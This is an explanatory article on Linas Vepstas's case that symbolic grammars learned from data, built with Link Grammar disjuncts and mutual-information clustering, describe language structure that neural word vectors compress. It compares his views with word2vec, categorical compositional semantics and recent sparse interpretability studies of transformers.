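# Linas Vepstas on symbolic and neural approaches to general intelligence

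## Vepstas, OpenCog and the two kinds of graph

Linas Vepstas (also written Vepštas) is a programmer and former theoretical physicist who works on OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with a person's general ability to learn and reason. He argues that the two main traditions in AI, symbolic systems and neural networks, describe the same structure in data, but that the neural description leaves part of it out. He concludes that a symbolic description is the better route to general intelligence, provided a machine learns it from data.

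According to *Dr. Linas Vepstas*, an undated Lifeboat Foundation biography, he earned his doctorate at Stony Brook University in 1985, led development of the accounting program GnuCash, and joined OpenCog in 2007, where he develops and maintains core infrastructure. Consistent with this account, OpenCog's own pages name Vepstas as the contact for the project, which they credit Ben Goertzel with pioneering. The copyright notice on *Link Grammar*, the home page of a language parser that OpenCog maintains, lists Vepstas for 2008 to 2022.

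His arguments are scattered, and the most accessible statement of them is OpenCog's *Learning*, the front page of the project's "learn" code repository. Vepštas (2021) presented the same ideas in *Explainable Patterns*, a set of slides for a workshop at that year's AGI conference, and Vepstas (2022) reported experiments in *Grammar Induction* at the next AGI conference. He has also argued the case for years on the OpenCog and AGI mailing lists, where he is blunter than in the papers and often easier to follow.

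### Symbols, vectors and links between words

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as named items and explicit relations or rules. A symbolic program might record a "throw" relation between "Kevin" and "ball", and a separate rule that thrown things move. A person can read and correct either entry. Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks by adjusting numerical weights. A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and a person cannot find an entry for "Kevin" in it.

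Each word in such a network has a vector, also called an embedding, which is a list of numbers built so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. In *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Scaruffi credits the discovery to Tomas Mikolov's team at Google, whose 2013 word2vec method computed vectors from the words that appear near one another in large collections of text.

McCoy (2025) illustrated the contrast for an audience with the sentence "the doctor by the lawyer saw the artist". A symbolic diagram shows that the doctor did the seeing, although "lawyer" stands next to the verb. A vector for the same sentence has no component that a reader could identify as the subject. McCoy compared the diagram to *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, where a viewer can name the girl and the earring, and the vector to a Jackson Pollock painting. McCoy presented it as an apparent paradox that neural networks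 have been so successful with language when their representations are so hard to interpret.

Vepstas represents sentences symbolically with Link Grammar, which Davy Temperley, John Lafferty and Daniel Sleator developed at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991. For each word, it lists the kinds of links that the word can form with words to its left and right. In "Kevin threw the ball", an S link joins the subject "Kevin" to "threw", an O link joins "threw" to its object "ball", and a D link joins the determiner "the" to "ball".

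Each link consists of two halves, called connectors. A connector has a label and a direction. For example, S+ connects to a partner on the right and S− to one on the left. A disjunct is one complete set of connectors that a word uses together in a sentence.

| Word | Disjunct used here | What the word needs |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin | S+ | a verb to the right |
| threw | S− & O+ | a subject to the left and an object to the right |
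| the | D+ | a noun to the right |
| ball | D− & O− | a determiner to the left and, beyond it, a verb |

In *Learning Language from a Large (Unannotated) Corpus*, Vepstas and Goertzel (2014) compare a connector to the tab of a jigsaw piece and a disjunct to the whole piece. A word order is valid when every tab has a match. With the entries above, "Kevin threw ball" fails because the D− tab on "ball" has no match, and "Kevin the ball threw" fails because "threw" has nothing to its right.

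Most words have several disjuncts. The dictionary entry for a common noun, D− & (S+ or O−), combines two, because a noun can be a subject or an object. "Saw" needs one entry as a tool and another as the past tense of "see", and the disjunct that fits the sentence is a clue to which the speaker meant. For this reason, Vepstas treats a disjunct as a very fine-grained part of speech and a first step towards meaning. The grammar is symbolic but also includes numbers, since the current parser gives each disjunct a numerical cost, which OpenCog describes as very roughly a log-likelihood.

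### Knowledge as a sparse graph

A parsed sentence is a small graph, a set of items with links between some of them. Vepstas extends this idea to everything else. In *Learning* he writes that "all knowledge is linked information", and he counts facts, rules, axioms, ontologies and decision trees as different names for local patches of a graph. Many patches look alike, and a grammar describes their similarities. Cutting every link of a labelled graph in half leaves a heap of jigsaw pieces. The kinds of piece make up a dictionary, and the rules for which tabs fit together make up a syntax. In his view, an item's meaning lies in its connections. Writing flattens a network of ideas into a line of words, from which the reader rebuilds the network.

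Vepstas (2019) made the most general version of the claim in *Sheaves*, an unfinished draft. He assumed almost nothing about the data except that it consists of pairs of related things, and argued that the structure one can extract from them is symbolic and has the form of a grammar.

OpenCog's AtomSpace implements this view of knowledge as a graph database of typed nodes and links. According to OpenCog's documentation, each node or link exists in only one copy and does not change, but the numbers attached to it can. For instance, the database would store a link between "Kevin" and "threw" once and raise an attached count each time the pair appeared in a text. Search queries are also graphs, so a program can store and search them like any other data.

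The thesis that everything is a graph excludes very little on its own, because one can draw any set of relations as a graph, including a neural network. Vepstas concedes that his sketch is so abstract that it is hard to disagree with or turn into code. A further claim about which sort of graph suits knowledge gives the thesis its content.

Vepstas identifies symbolic AI with sparse graphs and deep learning with dense ones. In a sparse graph each item links to only a few others, while in a dense graph most items link to most others. For example, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows about 50 million pairs. If each word linked to 20 others, the graph would contain 100,000 links, or 0.2% of the possible ones, and the entry for "ball" would fit on a few lines. In a standard neural-network layer, every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, so two layers of 1,000 units each have a million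 weights between them.

In the 2021 talk he went further and argued that sparse graphs are necessarily symbolic, because the two items at the ends of a link supply its label. But an engineer can label any weight in a dense layer the same way, by its row and column, so such labels don't set sparse graphs apart. Sparseness instead makes each item's list of neighbours, say twenty out of ten thousand, short enough to read and distinctive enough to tell the item from others. The argument also works only if the items already have names, which words do and the units of a neural network don't.

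Vepstas does not draw a sharp boundary between the two kinds of graph. Some regions of a sparse graph are dense. For example, a broad class such as "noun" takes part in many relations, while a single word takes part in few. He thinks structures like those of deep learning may be ideal for the dense regions.

In February 2019, in the AGI-list thread *Some thoughts about Symbols and Symbol Nets*, Vepstas called symbol systems and neural networks "two sides of the same coin". He wrote that both form networks and differ mainly in how they represent the network and how they assign and update its weights. In conventional logic, a link is either present or absent. Neural networks allow fractional weights, which he considers an improvement. They also force everything into vectors, which he considers a mistake, though an excusable one because the algebra of graphs is very similar to the algebra of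 vectors. He proposed keeping the graph of symbols and putting fractional weights on its links.

### What a symbol means

Any system built on symbols faces an old objection. When a chatbot talks about chairs, nothing obvious connects the symbol "chair" to the things people sit on. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière write in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad asked how the symbols of classical AI could acquire meaning "rather than merely inheriting it from human interpreters".

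Vepstas answers that a symbol is the name of a large, sparse network of hierarchical relations. "Chair" stands for all the facts one might know about chairs. It is also an English word with its own place in the network of grammar, so it connects the two networks. Reasoning can run on the network of facts, below the level of words, and grammar then turns the result into a sentence. Vepstas wants the machine to learn even the rules of reasoning from what it observes.

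It is doubtful that such a network can supply meaning if every relation in it comes from text. Harnad holds that it cannot, because symbols must be grounded in non-symbolic experience of sensing and acting. A chatbot summarises his view in *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek* (2025), published on Harnad's site.

Suppose a program learns only from counts of which words occur together, and someone replaces each word in its texts with its own arbitrary code. The program will learn the same graph with different labels, and nothing in that graph will connect the node once labeled "chair" to chairs. A defender of Vepstas can reply that a rich enough graph might fit the world in only one way, so that a node's position would determine what it refers to. This reply has some force, since people learn a good deal about unfamiliar things from descriptions alone, but they understand those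 descriptions through words whose meanings they have already learned from experience.

Vepstas intends to use the same method to interpret text, vision, sound and sensory data in general. But the work so far has mostly concerned written language, and OpenCog lists its vision component as a proof of concept.

Large language models face the same objection. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors of a model trained only on text are ever about dogs or rainstorms. Grounding therefore gives graphs no advantage over vectors as long as both approaches learn from text alone, and developers have for some years trained neural networks on images as well. Harnad and Vepstas also mean different things by "symbol". Harnad complains that language models only manipulate symbols, meaning tokens that a program handles without regard to what they stand for. Vepstas complains that neural networks have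 no symbols, meaning discrete named items that logic can work on.

### Learning the symbols

Vepstas therefore wants a machine to find symbolic structure in raw data. This programme differs both from traditional symbolic AI, in which experts write the rules, and from deep learning by itself. He and Goertzel laid out the plan in 2014. They rejected hand-written rules and machine learning from texts that experts have annotated, because both require people to formalise a language that is too complex and diverse to formalise fully.

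Vepstas and Goertzel proposed a program that learns in a loop. It starts with words as its "things" and uses mutual information, measured in bits, to find things that occur together more often than chance predicts. It then clusters similar things into classes, takes the classes as its new things, and repeats the process. Phrases such as "the book has" and "the dog has" would lead it to put "book" and "dog" in one class, the nouns. Because dogs bark in its texts and books never do, a later pass could split that class into animate and inanimate things. Vepstas and Goertzel guessed that the Web would certainly supply enough text for this, but were unsure whether Wikipedia would.

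The two started the loop with the assumptions that grammar takes the form of connectors and disjuncts, that a parser exists to assemble them, and that relations such as eat(X, Y) can express meaning. They meant the program to learn the content of a particular language within this framework.

Vepstas later raised this worry himself in *Sutton's bitter lesson* (2020), a mailing-list thread named after an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He called neural networks as much of a dead end for AGI as the hand-crafted English dictionary of Link Grammar, the parser he maintains. He argued that the designers of networks build in their own understanding of a problem without noticing. He then admitted that he might be doing the same with his notion of a pattern, and might "hit a wall someday". Richard Hudson, whose Word Grammar had influenced the 2014 proposal, suggested a learner in which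 people hand-craft only the initial set of pattern types. Vepstas replied that he was trying to build exactly that.

Vepstas's program learns from unannotated text, as large language models do in their basic training. In *Learning* he writes that neural networks depend on training sets marked up by people, usually graduate students, which is true of many image classifiers but not of that basic training. The difference is that his program is supposed to produce a dictionary of words, classes and labelled connectors, while a neural network ends with weights.

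Ben Goertzel saw less need to choose between symbolic and neural approaches. Goertzel (2019) defended using BERT, a neural language model, to adjust the weights on OpenCog's symbolic patterns. He explained that OpenCog could not feed as much data into its own graph as into a BERT-type model, though he expected to do without such help in the medium term. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, he describes a closer integration in Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, where an agent that draws on a large language model uses an AtomSpace as its long-term and working memory.

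Vepstas has kept to the learned graph. In a January 2025 exchange on the OpenCog list, which Griffith (2025) joined, he described much the same cycle as in 2014: find pairs, classify them, cut the graph into jigsaw pieces, classify those, and repeat. He reported that the repetition seemed to work, but that each batch could take up to a week to process, and that he had got stuck trying to replace the batches with a continuous stream.

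## How word vectors and grammar are related

The first pass of that cycle gives each word a record that is both a vector and a grammar entry. Vepstas's claim that neural networks and symbolic AI describe the same structure rests mainly on this construction, which needs little more than counting.

### From word pairs to jigsaw pieces

The program begins with ordered pairs of words. For the data sets in a report to colleagues, Vepstas (2017), in *Cosine Similarity and PCA*, used random trees: the program drew them over each sentence and counted the pairs of words that they happened to link. Let p(u,w) be the share of all counted pairs that have u on the left and w on the right. An asterisk stands for a sum over every word in that position, so p(u,∗) is the share of pairs with u on the left. The mutual information of a pair is then

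MI(u,w) = log₂( p(u,w) / ( p(u,∗) p(∗,w) ) )

Suppose the program has counted 1,000,000 pairs, with "throw" on the left in 500 of them and "ball" on the right in 1,000. The expected number of "throw"–"ball" pairs by chance is 0.5. If the pair actually occurs 50 times, that is 100 times as often as expected, so its score is log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. A pair that occurs exactly as often as expected by chance scores zero, and one that occurs less often scores below zero.

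These scores are enough for a rough parse. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the words of a sentence without forming a loop. The program picks the tree with the highest total score, a method Deniz Yuret proposed in the 1990s. In "kids throw the ball", suppose throw–ball scores 6.6 bits, kids–throw 4, the–ball 3, throw–the 1, and the other pairs less than 1. The best tree uses the first three links and totals 13.6 bits, while linking each word to the next would total only 8. The best tree links the verb to its object, across the article, although the program has no definition of a verb or an object.

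It then cuts every link in half and labels each half with the word that was at the other end.

| Word | Disjunct from this sentence |
|---|---|
| kids | throw+ |
| throw | kids− & ball+ |
| the | ball+ |
| ball | the− & throw− |

These connectors name particular words, whereas a finished grammar would use labels such as S and O. A later step, factorization, merges the connectors into classes.

After parsing many sentences, the program has a large table with a row for each word, a column for each disjunct, and a count in each cell. If "ball" occurred 60 times with "the− & throw−", 30 times with "a− & kick−" and 10 times with "the− & bounces+", its row is a vector with the values 60, 30 and 10, and zeros everywhere else. The row is also a dictionary entry, which allows "ball" to take any one of these three sets of connectors.

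Errors in the parses carry over into the table. Goertzel (2019) judged that the parser's output did not match human experts' parses well enough on texts of the size his team had been able to give it. Vepstas expects later stages to make up for such errors.

### Comparison with word2vec

The skip-gram version of word2vec trains a small neural network to predict which words occur near a given word. Goertzel (2017), in *word2vec within openCog language learning*, gave an example with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a middle layer of 300 units. In that example, the vector for "ball" consists of the 300 weights connecting the input for "ball" to the middle layer.

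Both methods therefore start from the words that appear around a given word. Vepstas's vectors have millions of components, nearly all zero, each with a human-readable name, whereas a word2vec vector has 300 unnamed components. The more important difference is what counts as context. In word2vec, "bites" has the same neighbours, "dog" and "man", in both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", but its disjunct is "dog− & man+" in the first sentence and "man− & dog+" in the second. In notes for a 2022 talk, *Automated Grammar Induction*, Vepstas added that a skip-gram runs one way, from a word to its context, while a grammatical link runs both ways, because a verb and its subject must agree on their roles.

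In March 2017, Goertzel proposed a compromise that kept word2vec but drew the contexts from parse trees. Vepstas replied that it would be better to replace the vector with the data structure that actually occurs in language. He said that the disjunct encodes something more complex than a word pair in a vector, and concluded that the project already had a "word2vec-like stage".

That reply narrows his claim considerably. A vector can record grammatical links as long as its components stand for disjuncts. Word2vec leaves out grammatical information because of how it defines a context, and an engineer can change that definition without giving up vectors. According to Goertzel (2018), by August 2018 one of the project's developers had experimented with skip-grams drawn from parses.

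### How much information the disjuncts add

Vepstas measured the difference by total mutual information, the average number of bits that one half of a pair gives about the other. His 2022 data sets had vocabularies of 100,000 to 500,000 words and up to 50 million distinct word pairs. He estimated that they were about a millionth of the size of Google's language models. Total mutual information was about 1.5 bits for word pairs and between 6 and 9 bits for word-disjunct pairs. He compared the two stages to a radio in which the first transistor amplifies the signal slightly and the next amplifies it a great deal.

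Some increase is expected, because a disjunct usually names several words and so gives more information about the word it belongs to than a single neighbour does. But part of the 6 to 9 bits probably comes from sparse data. If every disjunct in the table occurred exactly once, each would identify its word perfectly, and the total would be as high as possible even though the program had learned nothing it could apply to a new sentence.

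The 2017 figures suggest that this effect is real. Vepstas found a total of about 8 bits in a table of 446,000 distinct word-disjunct pairs from Wikipedia, and 3.9 bits in one of 7.5 million pairs, mostly from fiction. (He printed both as negative numbers because he subtracted in the opposite order.) On average, each pair occurred only 1.5 times in the small table and 2.3 times in the large one. The tables also came from different texts, so size may not explain the whole difference. But in 2022, removing rare entries also lowered the total. Vepstas found that almost two-thirds of the raw word-pair data was junk such as typing errors and stray web markup, but warned that trimming also removes place names and loanwords that occur only a few times.

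### Why vectors are almost right

Vepstas set out the theory behind the comparison in a 2018 paper, *Neural-Net vs. Symbolic Machine Learning*. He told the AGI list in 2019 that he wrote it to explain why neural networks work for language, why vectors are "almost" the right thing, and why they fall short.

Vepstas had given the core of the answer in a thread started by Yan King Yin, *A question about tensor product* (Yan, 2014). Yan wanted to build the meaning of a sentence by multiplying the vectors of its words into a tensor, a table of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. Vepstas replied that tensors and grammar obey nearly the same axioms. For example, "throw" can be represented by a table with a row for every possible subject and a column for every possible object. Supplying the object leaves a list with one number per subject, and supplying the subject then leaves a single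 number. A parser does the same with "throw" when it matches the O+ connector and then the S− connector. In both cases, a word with open places combines with other words until all the places are filled.

Grammar and word vectors treat word order differently. In Link Grammar, a connector that points left cannot join a word on the right. Vector algebra has no such rule, and Vepstas called the extra symmetry a "straight-jacket" on language. The simplest vector methods do lose word order. Matt Mahoney pointed out in the same thread that a sentence's vector is approximately the sum of its word vectors, and such a sum is the same for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".

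Yan objected, correctly, that the tensor product already depends on order, since the product of "John", "loves" and "Mary" differs from the product of the same vectors in reverse. The symmetry Vepstas had in mind is weaker. Rearranging the dimensions of any table of numbers loses no information, so nothing in the algebra requires an English subject to stand to the left of its verb. This matters if the vectors have to supply the grammar by themselves, but much less if a parser supplies it or if a network receives each word's position as part of its input, as the networks behind large language models do.

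### Adding grammar to vectors

Stephen Clark, Bob Coecke and their colleagues, working independently of Vepstas, kept word vectors and used grammar to decide how to combine them.

Clark and Pulman (2007), in *Combining Symbolic and Distributional Models of Meaning*, observed that symbolic methods explain how meanings combine but leave the meanings of words unanalysed, while vectors represent the meanings of words but don't explain how they combine. They proposed to multiply the word vectors together with vectors for grammatical roles such as subject and object, so that "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have different representations. Two sentences can also be compared by multiplying the similarities of the words in matching roles. If "man" and "woman" have a similarity of 0.8, "reads" and "browses" 0.7, and "magazine" and "newspaper" 0.9, then "man reads magazine" and "woman browses newspaper"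 have a similarity of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.5.

The scheme could compare only sentences with the same grammatical structure, so it could not match an active sentence with its passive counterpart. The product of three word vectors with 10,000 components each would have a trillion components, although the similarity score can be calculated without building it. Clark and Pulman left open how to find vectors for the roles.

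Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Clark went further in 2010. *Linguistics Using Category Theory* (Griffith and Master, 2018) explains their work with an example. A noun has type n and a sentence has type s. A transitive verb's type cancels one n on its left and one on its right, leaving s. Each noun is a vector and each transitive verb is a table, and the cancellations determine which numbers to multiply. Here is the example's table for "likes", with 1 for true and 0 for false.

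| Who likes whom | Maria | John | Cynthia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| John | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cynthia | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the table by the vector for "Maria" on the left and the vector for "Cynthia" on the right gives 1, so "Maria likes Cynthia" is true. "John likes Maria" also gives 1, while "Maria likes John" gives 0. Vectors and tables can represent who likes whom, as long as a grammar directs the calculation.

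This is good evidence that grammar and vectors fit together as Vepstas says. The verb's type is nearly the same thing as a Link Grammar disjunct, as he told Yan, and differs mainly in notation. But Coecke's group concluded that grammar and vectors should work together, which counts against Vepstas's doubt in 2014 that anyone should use tables of real numbers for words at all. He suspected that such methods worked "by accident", because the mechanics of the two systems are alike.

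Coecke's approach has its own gaps. Griffith and Master ask how to handle the enormous number of dimensions and how to fit the tables to real data, since the example requires knowing in advance exactly who likes whom. They also report a proof that, for the simplest kind of grammar, a strict version of the correspondence leaves each type of word with at most one dimension. Richer grammars avoid this problem.

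### Sheaves and stitching

Vepstas's own remedy is to record how the pieces fit together. He describes it with sheaves, a mathematical tool for building a whole out of local descriptions. They are like a set of district maps, in which each map shows one area and the roads that run off its edge show how to join it to the next.

In his draft on the subject, Vepstas calls a vertex with its half-links a seed. For a sentence, a seed is a jigsaw piece. Joining two seeds uses up a connector on each, and a parser joins seeds until no connector remains open, so he regards parsing as the same operation as the mathematicians' "gluing". Collecting the seeds from every sentence and grouping them by the word at their centre gives the dictionary of the language.

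Vepstas finds that ordinary word vectors lack a way to stitch words together. A word2vec vector for "ball" reflects the words that tend to occur near it, but has no connectors for building a sentence. Jigsaw pieces have these connectors, and can also be combined in stages. Once "throw", "the" and "ball" have joined, the only open connector is for a subject on the left, so the phrase behaves like the single word "sleep". The same rules therefore apply to words, phrases and larger structures.

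Disjuncts also leave out some context. The piece for "ball" in "kids throw the ball" doesn't include the word "kids", which is two links away. Because the program pools pieces from different sentences, a parser can assemble sentences that nobody has written. Any grammar must allow this, but some of the new sentences will be nonsense that recording more context would have ruled out.

The sheaf vocabulary has been hard to explain. Anton Kolonin, who worked on the language-learning project, described a sheaf in a 2018 design document as an "unclearly defined combination" of its parts. In July 2018 Vepstas acknowledged that his draft had confused everyone, and presented the 2018 paper as a second attempt that started from word2vec. That August he told Goertzel more simply that a spanning-tree parse produces both vectors and information about which word depends on which, while neural methods produce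 the vectors but not, in his view, proper dependencies. He added that any other algorithm that produced both could replace the parser, so his argument leaves room for a neural network that learns dependencies. In the sheaf draft he also allowed a neural network to judge which pieces are similar.

### The dispute over cosine similarity

To group words into classes, the program has to measure how similar their vectors are. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

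cos(w,v) = (w·v) / ( √(w·w) √(v·v) )

Here w·v is the dot product, found by multiplying the two words' probabilities for each disjunct and adding the results. A formula Vepstas printed in 2022 omits the denominator, leaving only the dot product, which grows with the words' frequency. His 2017 report has the full formula.

In that report he used the cosine to compare 803 frequent words with one another. Among the lower-case pairs, "night" and "day" scored 0.971 and "black" and "white" scored 0.967. He thought the list was excellent and "almost too good to be true", though it also paired "child" with "question" at 0.963. The highest scores went mostly to capitalised words, such as "He" and "There" at 0.994. He reasoned that the program had processed fewer examples of these words, which left fewer chances to detect differences between them. He concluded that he needed a better measure, one that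 did not give words higher scores because there was less data on them.

In the discussion that Vepstas (2017) opened with *Cosine similarity, PCA, sheaves (algebraic topology)*, Goertzel drew a different conclusion. He thought the collection of texts was far too small and cosine similarity was "fluky" for this purpose, and he recommended first compressing the vectors with a method like word2vec. Vepstas replied that the lower-case results were already good enough to start sorting words into classes.

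By August 2018 he had a theoretical objection. Cosine does not change when one rotates the vectors, which makes it natural for arrows in ordinary space. The rows of his table are probabilities, and rotating them can produce negative numbers, which are meaningless as probabilities. He argued that the right measure should come from information theory, and by 2022 he was using

MI(w,v) = log₂( (w·v) / ( (w·∗)(∗·v) ) )

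where ∗ is the sum of the vectors of all words. (A strict mutual information would also multiply the numerator by ∗·∗, but that number is the same for every pair and does not affect the ranking.)

Suppose two words occur only with the same single disjunct. Their cosine is 1, however common the disjunct is. If the disjunct makes up a share q of all uses in the language, the second formula reduces to log₂(1/q²). That is 2 bits when the disjunct accounts for half of all uses and 13.3 bits when it accounts for 1%. The new measure is therefore low when two words share only a context that most words share, which is an advantage over cosine on raw frequencies.

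Mutual information has a weakness too, because it gives the highest scores to rare words. Vepstas therefore added the average of the two words' log frequencies, which turns the formula into log₂( (w·v) / √((w·∗)(∗·v)) ). Apart from the logarithm, this is the cosine formula with each word's overlap with itself replaced by its overlap with the whole vocabulary, so the two measures are more similar than his criticism of cosine suggests.

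In any case, the criticism largely does not apply to word2vec, which implicitly uses mutual information. In March 2017 Goertzel drew the list's attention to a proof that word2vec in effect factorizes a table with a row for each word and a column for each context word. Each cell holds the mutual information of the pair minus a constant, so the cell for "throw" and "ball" would hold 6.6 bits minus that constant. Word2vec approximates this table as the product of two much narrower ones, and the rows of the first are the word vectors. These vectors therefore already discount common contexts before anyone computes a cosine. Jacob Goldberger showed that training also finds the best low-dimensional approximation to another information-theoretic measure of how words depend on their contexts. He also demonstrated a gap between the approximation and the full measure, so compression does lose some information.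 Vepstas returned to cosine in 2022, for vectors made of mutual-information scores.

The experimental case against cosine is weak. In the 2022 talk notes Vepstas called cosine "absolutely terrible", but said in a footnote that this was a subjective judgement made by eyeballing which words each measure treated as similar. In 2017 he had judged it excellent by the same method. He also remarked that some Jaccard distances, which measure how much two sets overlap, worked perhaps better than his information measures, which is some evidence against the view that information theory supplies the one correct answer. Similarity ratings from people who did not know which measure had produced each pair would be more convincing.

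The distribution of the new scores impressed Vepstas most. They form a nearly perfect bell curve when plotted for many pairs of words. Points scattered evenly over a sphere with very many dimensions would give such a curve, so he inferred that English spreads its words evenly over the possible patterns of grammar and uses syntax as fully as a language can. But many unrelated processes also produce bell curves. When he plotted the mutual information of 28 million word pairs, he found a lopsided curve and a bell curve centred near zero, and he attributed the bell curve to random sampling.

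## Why Vepstas expects explicit structure to lead to general intelligence

Grouping similar words turns the table of words and disjuncts into a grammar. Vepstas claims that this grammar restores what people need to read a model, and that a machine can repeat the procedure until it reaches common sense.

### Splitting the table in three

Vepstas describes the grouping as a factorization. Let p(w,d) be the share of all observations in which word w occurs with disjunct d. He writes this table as a product of three others:

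p(w,d) = Σ p_L(w,g) p_C(g,g′) p_R(g′,d), summed over all g and g′

Here g is a word class, such as common noun, and g′ is a grammatical relation, such as object.

Suppose "ball" makes up 1% of all uses of common nouns, 10% of the words in a text are common nouns serving as objects, and 0.2% of objects have the disjunct "the− & throw−". The probability of "ball" with that disjunct is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.002, or two in a million. For a noun half as common, such as "bat", it is one in a million, even if nobody in the text throws a bat. The grammar therefore covers combinations absent from the text. It also allows "throw the idea", since "idea" is a common noun too, and only finer word classes would rule out that phrase.

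Vepstas's example of a finished factorization is the hand-written English dictionary of Link Grammar. It has about 100,000 words, 2,000 word classes, several hundred relations and 30 million disjuncts. A full table of words and disjuncts would have 3 trillion cells. With 300 relations, the three smaller tables look like this:

| Table | What it connects | Cells | How full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | words and classes | 200 million | nearly empty |
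| Central | classes and relations | 600,000 | dense |
| Right | relations and disjuncts | 9 billion | nearly empty |

The left table is nearly empty because most words belong to only a few classes. If each word belonged to two classes on average, 0.1% of the table's cells would contain a number.

To learn such tables from text, a program has to cluster words and disjuncts at the same time. In the mailing-list thread *Unsupervised Lang*, Goertzel (2018) found this the most interesting part of the plan and thought many existing algorithms might do it. Vepstas replied that off-the-shelf software would not work, partly because every word also appears inside the connectors of other words. If the program puts "ball" and "bat" in one class, it must also merge the disjuncts "kids− & ball+" and "kids− & bat+" in the entry for "throw". If those disjuncts had counts of 30 and 20, the merged disjunct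 has a count of 50. Each merger therefore changes the vectors of words outside the class.

### One word in several classes

Ordinary clustering also fails on words with more than one sense. Suppose the program has observed "saw" 100 times, 70 with disjuncts it shares with "watched" and "heard", and 30 with disjuncts it shares with "hammer". If the whole row goes into the verb class, the noun disjuncts go with it, and the grammar will accept "she dropped the heard". Averaging the verb and noun uses doesn't help, because the average doesn't correspond to any part of speech. The program needs to put 70 of the observations in one class and 30 in another, which gives "saw" two entries in the left table.

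Vepstas argued in 2018 that the program should split words into senses while it clusters them, not before or after. By 2022 he was using a method he called "democratic voting", which he describes in *Automated Grammar Induction*. The members of a class vote on each candidate word according to how similar it is to them, and the class takes only the disjuncts that its members share. For example, "saw" can join "watched" and "heard" with its verb disjuncts, while its noun disjuncts remain available for another class. As the program lowers the threshold for admission, a class grows slowly at first and then explosively, so Vepstas sets the threshold just above the point where the explosive growth begins. He thought the resulting classes looked good, but said he could not measure this scientifically.

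The method can separate senses of a word only if they occur with different connectors. Both senses of "bank" are common nouns. Connectors that name particular words, such as "river" and "loan", can help to tell them apart, but merging those words into a general noun class removes that information.

### The argument about interpretability

In his 2021 slides, Vepštas used the factorization to explain both why neural networks succeed and why people cannot read them. His argument has four premises:

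1. Language data factor into a small dense table between two large sparse ones.
2. Neural networks capture the dense centre accurately, which is why they work.
3. They compress the sparse outer tables until these disappear.
4. The outer tables contain what a person can read, such as which words are nouns.

Vepstas concluded that making a network interpretable means factoring the sparse tables back out of it, which his algorithm does.

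The dictionary is good evidence that language can be factored this way. In *Testing the same unsupervisedly learned grammars on different kinds of corpora* (2019), another mailing-list thread, Goertzel added that Kolonin's team could learn correct word classes from correct parses, for words that occurred at least five times. Vepstas makes the stronger claim that the way linguists factor language matches its natural structure. But linguists may use classes only because nobody can write out millions of disjuncts by hand.

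The factorization is also not unique. Multiplying the left table by any invertible matrix and the central table by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. Vepstas acknowledged this in his 2018 paper, but argued that words have only a few senses, so the outer tables must be sparse, which excludes most of the alternatives.

In *Vector Parser*, a set of slides from 2021, Rob Freeman doubts that any single grammar can fit a whole language, and proposes context-specific word classes. For example, "happy" and "asleep" both fit in "the child is ___", but only "happy" fits in "the ___ child". Vepstas can put the two words in separate classes that share some disjuncts. This works as long as the number of classes stays well below the number of words, as it does in the English dictionary.

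The claim that neural networks capture the dense centre has less support. Gastaldi (2021), in *Why can computers understand natural language?*, discusses word2vec's implicit factorization, but that factorization has only two tables and no central table that matches the one in a grammar. Vepstas asserts the match in his slides without measuring it.

The claim that the outer tables disappear is too strong even for word2vec, whose main table still has a row for every word. With 100,000 words and 300 components, that table has 30 million numbers. Each row is a dense list of unnamed components instead of a short list of classes. But a row with two non-zero entries out of 2,000 can often be recovered exactly from 300 different mixtures of its entries, because so few patterns are possible. Compression may therefore hide the sparse structure without destroying it.

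Vepstas's account fits transformers, the networks behind large language models, less closely. A transformer also starts with one vector for each word or word fragment, but then recalculates it in every layer from the surrounding text. "Saw" gets different vectors in "she saw him" and "the saw broke". Much of what the network has learned is in the weights used for these calculations, which a factorization of word counts does not describe. Vepstas wrote in February 2019 that he had not studied BERT, an early transformer. His argument applies to transformers only by analogy, as a prediction that they contain sparse, readable structure in compressed form.

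### Sparse structure inside trained networks

Researchers have since tested versions of that prediction. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied transformers trained for text search, which represent queries and documents as dense vectors. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the transformers' output, leaving the transformers unchanged. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each dense vector as a few active features from a long list and is trained to reconstruct the original vector from them. The list had 32,768 features, of which 16 were active for each word or word fragment.

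Clavié and colleagues then treated the features as words and ranked documents with BM25, a keyword-matching formula from the 1990s. For the two models that normally represent a whole document as one vector, this worked better than ranking by the cosine similarity of those vectors. The features also varied in frequency roughly as words in a language do, with a few very common and most rare. Some corresponded to particular words and others to narrow or broad topics.

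The autoencoder would have produced sparse features from any input, so sparseness alone is weak evidence. The search results are better evidence, because searches using arbitrary features would not find the right documents. Each word's list of active features is much like a row of Vepstas's left table, and the team recovered these lists from a trained network in under two hours on one graphics processor. The features form a vocabulary, but they lack the connectors needed for a grammar.

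In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and made the networks themselves sparse by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they then removed as much of each network as they could while it still did the task. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

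The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later layer finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit still worked when the researchers disabled the rest of the network, but performance collapsed when they disabled the circuit itself.

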